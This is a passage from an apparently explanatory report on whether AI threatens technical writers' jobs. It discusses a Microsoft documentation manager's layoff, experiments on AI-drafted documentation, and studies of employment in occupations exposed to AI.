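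CWA has an interest in the answers because it is negotiating first contracts for Xbox workers, and AI is one of the main issues. Most of the Microsoft respondents are its members. CWA also left out the 395 respondents, more than half the total, who did not name their employer. Some of them may have withheld the name out of fear, so the published figures may understate that fear.

When CWA released the survey, it quoted Johanna Weststar of Western University, one of the researchers, as saying the data show that "fears and frustrations about AI are real and warranted". The survey can show that workers have these fears, but whether the fears are warranted depends on what Microsoft does, which a staff survey can't measure. Microsoft announced the Xbox job cuts after these workers had answered, but it blamed the cuts on poor results in the games business.

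### Does it pay to teach AI skills?

Williams's story probably spread because people saw a trap in teaching a skill that could make the teacher's own job less necessary. The argument that such teaching is against the teacher's interest goes like this:

1. An experienced writer learns how to get good documentation out of a language model. She knows what to put in the instructions, which mistakes to expect and how to check for them.
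2. The employer gains much more if she shares this. Microsoft, in a guide based on its own use of Copilot, advises companies to find people with a talent for leadership and have them run internal training. It also warns about knowledge that stays in silos.
3. Once the engineers have learned the method, the employer depends less on the writer. It keeps the gain whether or not it keeps her.
4. The employer can promise not to dismiss her, but an informal promise is hard to enforce, and the managers who made it may have moved on by the time of the next cuts.
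5. A writer who foresees all this may hold back. She can show engineers how to produce a draft without telling them how she finds the errors in it.

In the same guide, Microsoft writes that Copilot users notice a benefit once they save at least 11 minutes a day. If a training session helped 40 engineers save that much, the employer would gain 440 minutes a day, about one person's working day, while the teacher's salary would normally stay the same.

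The expected cost of teaching is the rise in her chance of losing the job, multiplied by what the loss would cost her. If, to use invented numbers, teaching raises her chance of a layoff within a year from 5% to 8%, and a layoff would cost her a year's pay, the expected cost is 3% of a year's pay. A modest bonus, or a slightly better chance of promotion, could then be enough to make teaching worthwhile.

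I don't expect that teaching engineers to use AI adds much to a writer's own risk from AI at a company like Microsoft. If one writer refuses to run a session, the company can ask another writer or use its own training staff, and engineers can experiment with a language model until they work out a method themselves. The writer who refused would face nearly the same risk and lose the credit for helping. In a company that counts AI use in performance reviews, refusing could be riskier than teaching.

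The trap is more real for writers as a group. If every documentation specialist at a company kept the method secret, engineers would learn it more slowly and the writers' jobs might last longer. But each writer does better by teaching it, whatever the others do, so the method is unlikely to stay secret.

Even if all the workers refused to teach AI, their employer would still have a lot of their past work to use. The Aspen Institute's *The Future of Workers and AI* argues that language models derive from countless decisions that people made in earlier work, and that workers should therefore have the power to bargain over data about their work. Documentation is an extreme case, because writers publish most of their output for anyone to read. West complained that Anthropic had trained its models on West's books. A company that wants AI to imitate its documentation already has thousands of finished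 pages and a record of every correction.

The pages leave out judgement that nobody wrote down, such as knowing which engineer's description to distrust or which harmless-looking instruction is dangerous. This is the knowledge a worried teacher could most easily keep back, and Microsoft's dashboards would not show that it was missing, because they measure how often people use a tool. The company might find out only when customers began reporting errors.

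### Does visible AI skill protect a career?

The usual reply is that a worker known to be good with AI is safer than one who is not. Employers' behavior lends this some support. Liuson told managers to consider AI use in reviews. Tina Gupta, of the insurer New York Life, told UNLEASH that her company had set an AI goal for every employee and would consider it in final ratings. Teaching AI also makes a person known outside her own team, which should help her find another job inside or outside the company.

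But a skill protects a worker best when few others have it, and mandates and training both make AI skills common. A writer who could get reliable drafts from a language model would have stood out in 2023, but only meets the minimum once a company requires AI use in every role. Someone who teaches these skills loses her advantage sooner, unless she keeps learning faster than her students.

Managers may also reward the wrong people. David Murray, who runs a company that sells performance review software, told UNLEASH that he had seen too many teams reward the loudest adopters of new tools and overlook quieter colleagues who brought about the real change. A manager can easily miss an employee's work teaching other teams, because the benefit appears in those teams' results. Feedback from colleagues can reveal that work, but *'Retired': Microsoft phases out Perspectives peer feedback tool* (Chowdhury,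 2026) reports that Microsoft was retiring Perspectives, its tool for collecting such feedback, in August 2026. Unless the new review system gathers colleagues' views in another way, a manager may know little about how much the teacher helped.

Williams's layoff shows that teaching AI doesn't guarantee a worker's job, though it may lower the risk of being laid off. If AI teachers faced half the risk their colleagues did, Microsoft would still lay off some of them.

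The Xbox survey offers indirect evidence on both arguments. Most Microsoft respondents expected layoffs from automation or outsourcing within two years, but nearly half thought they were unlikely to lose their own jobs in the coming year. People who expect others to be laid off instead of them have little reason to hide what they know. This weakens the prediction that fear of AI will lead many employees to withhold knowledge, at least until layoffs are closer.

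CWA's published results include no question about hiding AI use from managers or keeping methods from colleagues. Even the share who reported using AI, 46%, is uncertain, because workers might hide their use from managers, who could raise targets because of the time saved, or from colleagues who disapprove. Over 70% of respondents were extremely concerned that AI steals intellectual property, so an Xbox worker who likes the tools might well keep quiet about them in a union survey.

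A better test would be to ask workers whether they had found a useful AI method in the past six months, whether they had shown it to anyone, and how likely they thought a layoff was for them. If the incentive argument is right, those who feel at risk should share less than colleagues in similar jobs who feel safe. To test the reply, an employer could compare layoffs among staff who taught AI with layoffs among staff who did not but had the same role, seniority and ratings. Microsoft presumably has the records to do this.

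Giving workers more influence over how they use AI might make them more willing to adopt it. In the survey, those with more influence had better experiences with AI, even after the researchers allowed for pay, job security, length of time in the industry and studio size. But people who like AI may also seek more say over it, and CWA acknowledges that a survey taken at one time can't show whether influence is the cause.

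An enforceable promise would probably matter more to teachers than influence. A company could guarantee staff their jobs for a fixed period after they train others, or promise them a new role if the old one disappears. Union contracts can make such promises binding. A group of quality assurance workers at an Xbox studio has won limited protections on AI, but most of the more than 3,500 unionised workers at Microsoft's studios are still negotiating. Even if Williams's colleagues had formed a union, she might not have been able to join, because US labour law does not protect supervisors' right to organise.

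## Experiments on AI-written documentation

Lessons like Williams's could make documentation specialists less necessary, depending on how much of the specialists' work an engineer can do with a language model. Researchers have run experiments on parts of this question since 2023, and the studies closest to software documentation date from 2025 and 2026.

### How a company makes a page with AI

Microsoft has published rules for using AI on Microsoft Learn, its documentation website. An author plans an article, uses AI to generate part of it, reviews and revises that part, and writes the rest. The author also tests any AI-written code, either by hand or automatically. If the article passes checks on formatting and wording, Microsoft can publish it with a note at the end acknowledging the role of AI. The company says that AI-generated content "isn't always accurate".

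The rules don't specify the author's profession, so the author could be a technical writer or an engineer who had attended Williams's session. The table compares the older division of work with the one AI makes possible.

| Step | Who did it before | Who can do it with AI | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing that a page is missing or outdated | A writer | An agent that reads code changes and support questions | The agent misses changes that nobody linked to a page |
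| Gathering the facts | A writer, by questioning engineers and trying the software | An engineer, or a writer who collects files for the model | The model lacks facts that nobody wrote down |
| Drafting | A writer | A model, on instructions from an engineer or a writer | Invented features, generic text, skipped sections |
| Checking | The writer, engineers and an editor | An engineer or a writer | People approve text they haven't read or tested |
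| Revising after publication | A writer | An agent, with a person's approval | The code changes and the page does not |

### Finding the pages that need work

AI coding agents often change software without changing its documentation. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) examined 29,669 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's files) that five AI agents had made in open-source projects. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed code but no documentation files.

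That figure overstates the neglect, because many code changes don't need new documentation. The rate was 77.5% for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. The 55.2% rate for new features is more worrying, since users usually need those explained. The data end in August 2025 and include no figure for human programmers, who may neglect documentation just as often.

The gaps also tended to last. When an agent changed a code file without updating the documentation, a later change to that file came with documentation within 90 days only 24% of the time, compared with 48% for files the agent had documented the first time. If agents let engineers change code faster and this pattern continues, documentation departments will have more work.

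A company can also use agents to find the gaps. Masoero (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describes a system at Amazon that maintains the documentation of a service for A/B testing (comparing versions of a product on different groups of users). It works like this:

1. A customer sends a question to the support team.
2. One agent drafts an answer using only the documentation, and an engineer gives an answer too.
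3. Another agent compares the two. If the engineer knew something that the documentation lacks, the agent records a gap.
4. A third agent drafts a new or corrected page and runs an automated review of it.
5. A person reviews the draft, and the team publishes it only if that person approves.

For example, one customer asked why a long analysis had disappeared. The first agent suggested some plausible reasons, but all of them were wrong. The engineer knew that a scheduled update had restarted the machine and that the restarted job was then subject to an undocumented time limit. That limit went on the list of gaps.

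In 43 days the system processed 499 questions and found 92 gaps, more than 90% of which were topics with no documentation. It drafted each fix in under five minutes. Another agent checked for code changes that might have made a page wrong. It found none during the trial, partly because it could check only code that someone had already linked to a page.

The repairs seem to have helped. Masoero had the agent answer 35 of the original questions again from the repaired documentation, and a panel of language models rated the new answer better 71% of the time. A human check of the same 35 pairs gave a similar result. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the team had just repaired the pages with those questions in mind.

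The Amazon system does much of the noticing and drafting, and a person reviews the result. Masoero did not measure how long the review took, so we can't tell from the trial whether the system saved work overall. The system also depends on engineers who answer customers and know things the documentation lacks.

### Drafting faster

The best-known experiment on writing with AI is by Noy and Zhang (2023). They assigned hundreds of college-educated professionals mid-level writing tasks, such as a company-wide email on a sensitive topic, and gave a random half access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. About 80% of that half used it. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which reanalyses the texts, reports that average writing time in the experiment fell by 40% and graded quality rose by 18%.

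Later experiments have mostly confirmed the gain in speed. The effect on quality is less certain, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). The review suggests that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong writers on simple tasks largely because people submit its output with little or no editing. That may be fine for an email, but it is riskier for instructions on erasing a phone remotely, because fluent text can still name the wrong setting.

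*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports an experiment in which the benefit of AI depended heavily on the task. On document tasks, staff using AI did 34% better on completion time and 17% better on quality than the control group. On data tasks, their quality was 12% lower than the control group's, and they saved no significant time.

Technical documents require much more specific knowledge than emails. Dhingra, Menon and Antony (2026) report the largest saving for such documents in *A Chain-of-Thought Prompt Engineering Framework for Automated Technical Specification Generation*. They work for a consultancy, and their study took place at an Australian wholesaler that was moving more than 250 links between its computer systems to Microsoft's cloud. Each link needed a technical specification, which tells engineers how to build it.

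The team first prompted GitHub Copilot to write a whole specification at once, but it produced generic text, skipped sections without warning and made unstated design assumptions. The team then split the job into stages. They gave the model the business requirements, the company's standards, a template and some approved examples, and had it draft about three quarters of the document. They required it to leave a placeholder wherever it lacked material instead of inventing something. Diagrams and error-handling tables came in a second phase, and people checked the results throughout.

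With this method, 15 specifications took 300 hours of work instead of 793, a saving of 62%. Reviewers rated the drafts 74% accurate on average. The time saved fell from 71% for the simplest group of documents to 59% for the most complex, and accuracy fell from 91% to 62.5%.

These numbers are probably too favourable. The study had no randomised control group, the 300 hours leave out the time spent developing the method, and the "before" figure for four of the 15 documents was an expert's estimate. The people who developed the method also evaluated it.

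*Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification* (2025) gives a much lower figure. An analyst at another IT consultancy looked at AI drafts of specifications and estimated that they would save only 10% to 15% of the time, because they lacked the detail developers need. This is one person's guess, but the analyst had written such documents by hand. The method probably explains part of the difference, since Dhingra and colleagues put a lot of work into preparing the model's input.

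Both studies concern documents that engineers write before the software exists. When the code already exists, a model has something exact to describe, and the results look better. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) presents a tool meant to produce descriptions accurate and complete enough to be equivalent to the code. Developers found these descriptions more useful for understanding and editing code than the original human-written ones. The descriptions explain what the code does, but an Intune administrator also needs to know when to use a setting and what might go wrong, which the code may not reveal.

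Open-source developers were already using ChatGPT for documentation. *Developers and Generative AI* (2026) found 46 such cases and judged about 90% of them successful. In one, a contributor proposed adding installation commands to a project's documentation and explained that they had asked ChatGPT because they didn't know how to write them. Someone who doesn't know the right command can't tell whether the model has made one up.

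Some newer systems try to check the documentation they write. The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes one that uses separate agents to read the code, search for background, write and verify, and another agent to coordinate them. Another system tests whether the documentation matches what the program does when it runs. Such tests can catch an invented feature but are less likely to catch a missing warning, because a page can leave out a warning without contradicting anything the program does.

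### Checking what the model wrote

Writers who use AI say that checking its output takes up much of the time it saves them. *Look Before You Prompt, and After* (Bhat, Bui and Guo, 2026) analyses interviews with 17 people who write instructional material with language models, most of them technical writers. The interviewees described comparing drafts with official sources, running the code and looking up claims, because they would be held responsible for the result.

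The same researchers then watched 16 people at work, 11 of them technical writers, and saw much less checking. Each person wrote a short programming tutorial twice, with 15 minutes for each version, and used whatever AI tools they preferred for one of the versions. Fourteen of the AI-assisted tutorials contained code, but only three people confirmed that the code worked. One ran out of time setting up the software, and ten never tried to run the code.

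For the other version, participants used an editor the researchers had built, which runs code at the press of a button. This time, 15 of the 16 ran their code, and four of them found errors. People seem to have skipped checking more because switching programs was inconvenient than because they thought checking was unnecessary. Fifteen minutes is very short, and professionals with a real deadline and a reputation to protect might check more. The study measured how confident people felt about their tutorials, but not whether readers could follow them.

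In most companies, the writer is only the first person to check a page. For *A Second Set of Eyes*, Bhat, Arawjo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 people with long experience of technical writing and found up to five stages of review. The writer tests the page, engineers check the facts, and other writers or editors check the language and structure. Sometimes a tester who didn't help write the page, usually from quality assurance, follows the instructions as a new user would. After publication, customers report what is still wrong.

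These reviews often fail because engineers have their own deadlines and writers have no authority to make them read anything. One writer described reviewers who read the title and the first line, skim the headings and approve the page. Writers get around this by asking each engineer a few precise questions, joining the engineers' meetings, or using a public channel to name the people who haven't replied. Managers rarely see this work, because the systems that track documentation don't record it.

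Language models are not yet a good substitute for these reviewers. In the interviews by Bhat and colleagues, 25 of the 31 participants reported problems with AI feedback on their pages. A model without access to the company's internal records can rate an incomplete page as complete because it cannot check the page against those records. Better models will have the same problem unless the company gives them access, which many of the writers' employers would not allow for security reasons. Technical writers have an interest in describing their work as hard to replace, but this complaint is specific and easy to test.

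The Amazon trial gives some idea of how many errors a reviewer has to find. The judges, again a panel of language models, could compare 302 of the agent's factual claims with the engineer's reply, and found that 57 (19%) contradicted it. The agent made another 813 claims that the reply neither confirmed nor denied, and someone would have to check those separately.

It is unclear how closely people check documentation written by agents. In *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?*, Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues (2026) counted 1,478 documentation pull requests from AI agents and 519 from humans in popular open-source projects. They also looked at 119 files that a person had edited after an agent. In 41 of them, the person deleted nothing, which could mean that the agent's text was good or that the person didn't read it.

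Microsoft's review of its documentation has failed at least once. Driessen (2026), a software engineer, wrote in February that Microsoft Learn had published a garbled, apparently AI-generated copy of a well-known diagram of his. Arrows were missing or pointed the wrong way, and a label read "continvoucly morged" instead of "continuously merged". According to Windows Central's *Microsoft caught plagiarizing graphics with AI slop*, a Microsoft vice president said the diagram appeared to come from an "overzealous vendor" and promised an investigation. The diagram is no longer on the site.

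Anyone who read the diagram's labels would have seen the mistake, so probably nobody at Microsoft read them before publication. The company's rules for Microsoft Learn describe how authors should review text and code, but may not have covered a contractor's picture. One bad diagram is weak evidence of the error rate across a huge website. But a reader who knew the subject could spot this error at a glance and would be much less likely to notice a wrong default setting in an otherwise fluent paragraph.

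### Task transfer from writers to engineers

Most of these experiments compare people with and without AI at their own jobs. Williams's session instead raises the question of whether engineers with AI can do a writer's job. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment, which took place in 2024 at IG, a British online trading company.

*Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants outlined and then wrote an article on investing for a company's website, a task web analysts normally do. The participants were 12 web analysts, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists. Researchers gave a random selection of them an AI tool. Writing the article took 22 minutes on average with AI and 87 without.

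With AI, all three groups produced equally good outlines, but the technology specialists wrote weaker articles. They scored 3.42 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.96 for the web analysts and 3.92 for the marketing specialists. The researchers call this limit a "GenAI wall". AI can help people do a job close to their own about as well as people who specialise in it, but not a distant one. The study included only 12 web analysts, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

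Although the engineers fell short, the reason suggests bad news for documentation writers. Candelon and Bojinov (2026) explain in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* that the technology specialists treated the articles like technical documentation. They made the AI's drafts shorter and more direct, and deleted the sales language and the invitations to sign up. These habits spoil a marketing article but suit a documentation page. Engineers also already know the facts that a writer would have to ask them for.

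Engineers often lack a sense of what the reader doesn't know. One writer told Bhat and colleagues that engineers want to explain every button they made, while the writer cares about how the user gets the job done. Others described experts leaving out a step because it seemed obvious. So engineers are probably closer to documentation than to marketing, though not as close as another technical writer would be. An experiment that gave engineers and documentation writers the same AI tool and the same page to write would settle this better than the IG study can.

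Task transfer also requires someone to put the writers' knowledge into a form engineers can use. Dhingra and colleagues wrote down their instructions to the model and stored them in the kind of system programmers use for code, so that coworkers could review and reuse them. Once a company has such a collection, a template and good examples, an engineer can produce a passable draft without knowing why the instructions work.

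Teaching people how to work with AI may do less than this. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) is a field experiment on training staff to write documents with Copilot. Only 33.8% of pairs who followed a structured procedure reached the quality threshold within 30 minutes, compared with 68.8% of pairs who didn't, though the time of day may explain part of the gap. In a second task, people who had learned to treat AI as a "thought partner" did about as well as people with standard Copilot training. Williams was teaching something more concrete, how to produce documentation, so her session may well have been more useful. But a company can't assume that engineers will write good pages just because they attended a course.

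Some organisations already treat documentation as a task for the people who build the software. *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (2025) lists keeping documentation up to date as one of developers' tasks, and suggests asking AI to find the pages that a code change has made wrong. Umbraco's *AI Contribution Guidelines* encourage the software company's employees to write documentation with AI, but the company does not currently accept AI-assisted contributions from outsiders. This distinction makes sense if checking is the hard part, because employees can more easily find out how the product behaves and will still be there when a reader reports a mistake.

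### An illustrative staffing calculation

Suppose a company has ten documentation writers who each work 40 hours a week, or 400 hours in total. They spend 60% of their time drafting, which here includes rewriting old pages, and the rest planning, checking and arranging reviews. The numbers in this example are invented, although the 40% saving used below lies between the consultancies' figures of 10–15% and 62%.

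If AI cuts drafting time by 40%, the writers spend 144 hours drafting instead of 240. Their total falls by 24%, to 304 hours, which is the work of 7.6 people. The company could then employ fewer writers, or keep all ten and ask for about 32% more pages.

Demand could plausibly rise by that much. Most of the gaps at Amazon were missing pages, and Microsoft says AI lets it publish examples in more programming languages and cover new subjects faster. But a company has to be willing to pay for the extra pages, and one trying to protect its profit margin may prefer the savings.

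Next, suppose engineers start drafting pages with AI.

| Situation, with the same number of pages | Writers' hours per week | Writers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 400 | 10 |
| AI cuts drafting time by 40% | 304 | 7.6 |
| The same, but extra checking takes up half the time saved | 352 | 8.8 |
| Engineers draft half the pages with AI | 232 | 5.8 |
| Engineers draft all the pages with AI | 160 | 4 |

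Task transfer reduces the need for writers much more than faster drafting does, even though a person still works on every page. In the last row, the company would not need ten writers again until the number of pages rose by 150%.

However, if engineers draft as fast as the writers did with AI, they spend 144 hours a week drafting, and the company's total is still 304 hours. If they take twice as long, they spend 288 hours, and the total rises to 448, which is 12% more time than the company spent on documentation before AI. It would probably also spend more money, since engineers tend to earn more than writers. The company could still believe it had saved six salaries, because the engineers' extra hours would not appear in the documentation budget.

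When engineers do all the drafting in this calculation, the remaining 160 hours are planning, checking and coordination, which is close to a documentation manager's job. By this reasoning, Microsoft would have had more reason to cut writers than to cut Williams. It could have had more reason to cut her if she mainly supervised writers and fewer of them remained, or if it thought the engineers' own managers could do the coordinating.

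### From hours saved to jobs cut

A randomised experiment can show how AI affects time and quality on a set task, because chance decides who gets the AI and the two groups are otherwise alike on average. The IG and public-sector experiments do this well. The Amazon and Australian studies are closer to real documentation work, but other things may have changed along with the AI.

None of these studies tracked whether employers later cut staff. West expected language models to end technical writing as a full-time job, but a 62% reduction in the time spent on a specification can't confirm that, because an employer might respond by dismissing people, leaving vacancies empty, or clearing a backlog of missing pages. The experiments also tend to end when the text is finished, before customers find the mistakes and someone has to correct them.

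A large company could run a better test by introducing AI drafting in randomly chosen documentation teams first and in the rest a year later. After the first year, it could compare the two groups' staff numbers, pages published, customer complaints and hours engineers spent writing. This would show how AI drafting affects the average team's staffing.

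## Employment data on workers exposed to AI

No company has published the result of such a test. Economists have instead looked for AI's effects in payroll records, household surveys and layoff announcements. Most find little change in total employment. The losses they do find mainly affect people in their early twenties whom employers never hired. Williams had 24 years of experience and lost a job she already held, so her layoff doesn't fit this pattern.

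### How researchers measure exposure

Economists identify the jobs AI could affect by estimating each occupation's AI exposure, which is how much of its work AI could do or assist with. In a widely used measure that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, raters judge which of an occupation's tasks a language model could help someone finish in half the time.

Researchers at Microsoft started from what people actually ask AI to do. For *Working with AI* (2025), they took 200,000 anonymised conversations that members of the public had with the company's Copilot assistant in 2024. They then calculated an "AI applicability score" for each occupation:

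1. A language model matches each conversation to work activities from O*NET, a US government database of what people in each occupation do. It matches the user's goal and the AI's action separately. For example, if an administrator asks how to erase a lost phone, the goal is to operate a device, while Copilot's action is to explain a technical procedure.
2. The researchers leave out activities that make up less than 0.05% of conversations. They treat the rest alike, so a very popular activity counts no more than a fairly rare one.
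3. For each remaining activity, they multiply the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task by the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of that kind of work.
4. They weight each result by how important the activity is to the occupation, and add the results up.
5. They do this once for users' goals and once for the AI's actions, and average the two.

Suppose writing is half of an occupation's work and repairing machines is the other half. If Copilot completes 80% of writing requests, handles a moderate part of the work in half of them, and hardly ever gets questions about repairs, the score is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.2. (These numbers are invented.)

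Technical writers and editors were among the 40 highest-scoring occupations when the study came out in July 2025. Microsoft's researchers had therefore identified documentation as highly exposed 14 months before the company laid Williams off. This doesn't mean the managers who chose to cut her post had read or cared about the study.

Counting the AI's actions is especially relevant to documentation, because an administrator who gets a good answer from Copilot may never open the page that explains the same procedure. AI can affect technical writers both by drafting their pages and by answering their readers. But Copilot may still need the pages as a source, and someone has to keep them correct.

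The researchers warned against treating a high score as a forecast of job losses, because their data don't cover how employers respond. They gave the example of cash machines, which took over one of bank tellers' main tasks. Banks then opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose. Similarly, a company whose writers work faster could publish more pages.

The score is also an imperfect measure of work, because people use a free public assistant for homework and holidays as well as for their jobs, and companies may use AI differently. Language models have improved a lot since 2024, so the score probably understates what AI can now do in most office jobs.

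### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting employment comes from the records of ADP, which handles payroll for about one in six American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses these records to track employment by age and occupation since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The November 2025 edition reports a 16% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. This estimate controls for changes that affect a whole firm, so a company-wide hiring freeze would not count as an effect of AI.

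The same economists published a revision in August 2026, which they summarise in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The gap for young workers is now 19%. It was 15% on the same measure a year earlier. (The 16% comes from a different calculation, so the increase is four points, not three.)

The 19% is the gap between two groups of young workers, not a 19% fall in employment. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, the more exposed group had 89 at the end and the less exposed group had 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Nearly half the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

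Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The adjustment seems to come mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and much less from workers leaving or losing their jobs. Base pay has hardly changed.

The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. In occupations where AI mainly complements workers, employment is flat or rising, particularly among the more experienced. The revision distinguishes codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, learned through practice. Employment losses among young workers appear in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, while employment has grown among experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge.

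Documentation is hard to place in this scheme because a finished page is codified knowledge, but writing it takes tacit knowledge. On this account, a junior writer who mainly tidies up pages would be vulnerable, while someone who has managed documentation for many years should be much less so.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Two findings support AI as an explanation. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. The end of the pandemic hiring boom also can't be the whole explanation, because by November 2022 young workers in exposed jobs were already back to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to their peers, and they have since fallen below it.

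Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. The gap shrinks when the economists account for education, some of the trends began before people widely used generative AI, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the ADP records do. Improvements to the data also made the estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring more sensitive to technical choices. These problems cast serious doubt on the exact figure of 19%, but less on the broader finding that young workers in exposed jobs have fallen behind, because US government records show a similar pattern by age and industry.

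The finding also fits reports on recent graduates. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) describes new data suggesting that some graduates, especially those in computing, face a job market as hard as in a major recession.

### Studies that find little change

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks the occupational mix of the whole workforce, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. If clerks fell from 5% of workers to 4% over a few years, the mix would have shifted by one percentage point towards other jobs. Mass automation should make the mix shift unusually fast, because employers would employ fewer people in jobs AI can do.

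Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* finds a broadly stable labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) finds that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this began before AI was common at work. Changes in employment and unemployment had no visible relation to workers' exposure to AI.

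Later editions seem to have reached much the same conclusion. Fortune's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* reports that people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed for longer than before. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that AI has changed the content of jobs more than it has eliminated them, and that the pace of change resembles that of earlier technologies such as computers and the internet.

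In 2023 and 2024, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 exposed occupations, including journalism, customer support and software development, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Many used chatbots, but the economists found no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average change of more than 2%. Users reported saving only about 3% of their working time, or little more than an hour a week.

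A June research note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which runs the payroll project, cites a contrary finding by Johnston and Makridis. Using American data up to 2024, they found that a sector's exposure to AI was associated with higher employment. The note also cites Tucker, who found that hiring of early-career workers fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT appeared, though part of that decline may have begun earlier.

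Payroll data in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* show that, for all ages combined, employment has grown slowest in the occupations most exposed to AI, but only by a small margin. Richardson, in a monthly commentary from ADP's research arm, reports that employment in exposed occupations contracted in June. That may be an early sign of a wider effect, but one month is too short to tell.

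### Jobs that employers never filled

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, published a larger estimate in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The Burning Glass Institute describes the report as a study of how AI is narrowing entry to office careers.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) estimates that the United States would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. The country has about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

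The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring, writing that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." This is arithmetically plausible, since a fall of 700,000 is about 2% of white-collar jobs over more than three years, and employers could easily reach that by not replacing some of the people who retire or resign.

Job advertisements show a similar pattern. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. That average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, so it may exaggerate the decline if those industries recruited unusually many beginners then.

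The 1.5 million figure is the gap between actual employment and a trend line fitted to 15 earlier years. It includes the effect of anything that slowed office hiring after 2019, so it is not an estimate of jobs lost to AI. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy pandemic hiring as factors. The gap also depends on the trend's starting year, which affects its slope. A steeper trend makes the gap larger.

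Microsoft is connected to this report through RAISE US. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists it among the group's anchor partners, with Amazon, Anthropic and others. A large employer would probably prefer a finding that companies are hiring less to one that they are dismissing people because of AI. But RAISE US has a reason to stress disruption, since its purpose is to help workers through it. The main finding, though, rests on employment counts that other economists can check.

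Dror Poleg, a commentator on work and technology, does a similar calculation for nine leading software companies in *Are You Unhired or Unfired?* (2026). At the end of 2025, they employed about 185,000 (16%) fewer people than their revenue would have implied before 2020. This method has the same flaw as Microsoft's revenue-per-employee figures, which rise whenever the company rents out more computing power.

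### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Comparison | Period | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | November 2022 to June 2026 | 19% gap in employment |
| Yale Budget Lab | Occupational mix of all US workers, against earlier periods | 33 months from November 2022 | Slightly faster change, unrelated to exposure |
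| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers who did and didn't use chatbots | Surveys in 2023 and 2024 | No measurable effect on pay or hours |
| Johnston and Makridis | US sectors with more and less exposure | Up to 2024 | Higher employment with more exposure |
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | US white-collar jobs, against the 2005–19 trend | Up to 2026 | 1.5 million fewer jobs |

The Stanford and Yale results can both be right. Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different groups of workers. If workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations were 2% of the workforce, for example, a 19% shortfall among them would be only about 0.4% of all jobs, which would barely affect the occupational mix.

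The Danish surveys and the data used by Johnston and Makridis end in 2024, when AI agents were much less capable. A null result from 2024 is therefore weak evidence about the autumn in which Williams lost her job. Most of the widening that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report between July 2025 and June 2026 came too late to be included in the first Yale report.

The country could matter too, though it is hard to say how much. Denmark has few of the giant technology companies that hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. If the American gap is partly a result of that hiring and the cuts that followed, a Danish study would be less likely to find a similar gap.

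The definition of exposure can also hide an effect. Two occupations may have the same exposure score even though people use AI to replace workers in one and to help them in the other. An economist who groups both as "exposed" may find no change on average. The Stanford results differ sharply between these two uses, which suggests that the distinction is more informative than a single score.

The effect of interest rates is the hardest to separate from AI's, because American rates began to rise in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates discourage the spending on future growth that pays for many software and office jobs. The Burning Glass figure combines the two effects, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues try to separate them by adjusting for workers' exposure to rate rises. Their result is therefore better evidence on AI, although it covers a narrower group. AI is probably part of the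 reason employers are hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs, but none of these studies can reliably measure how large a part.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

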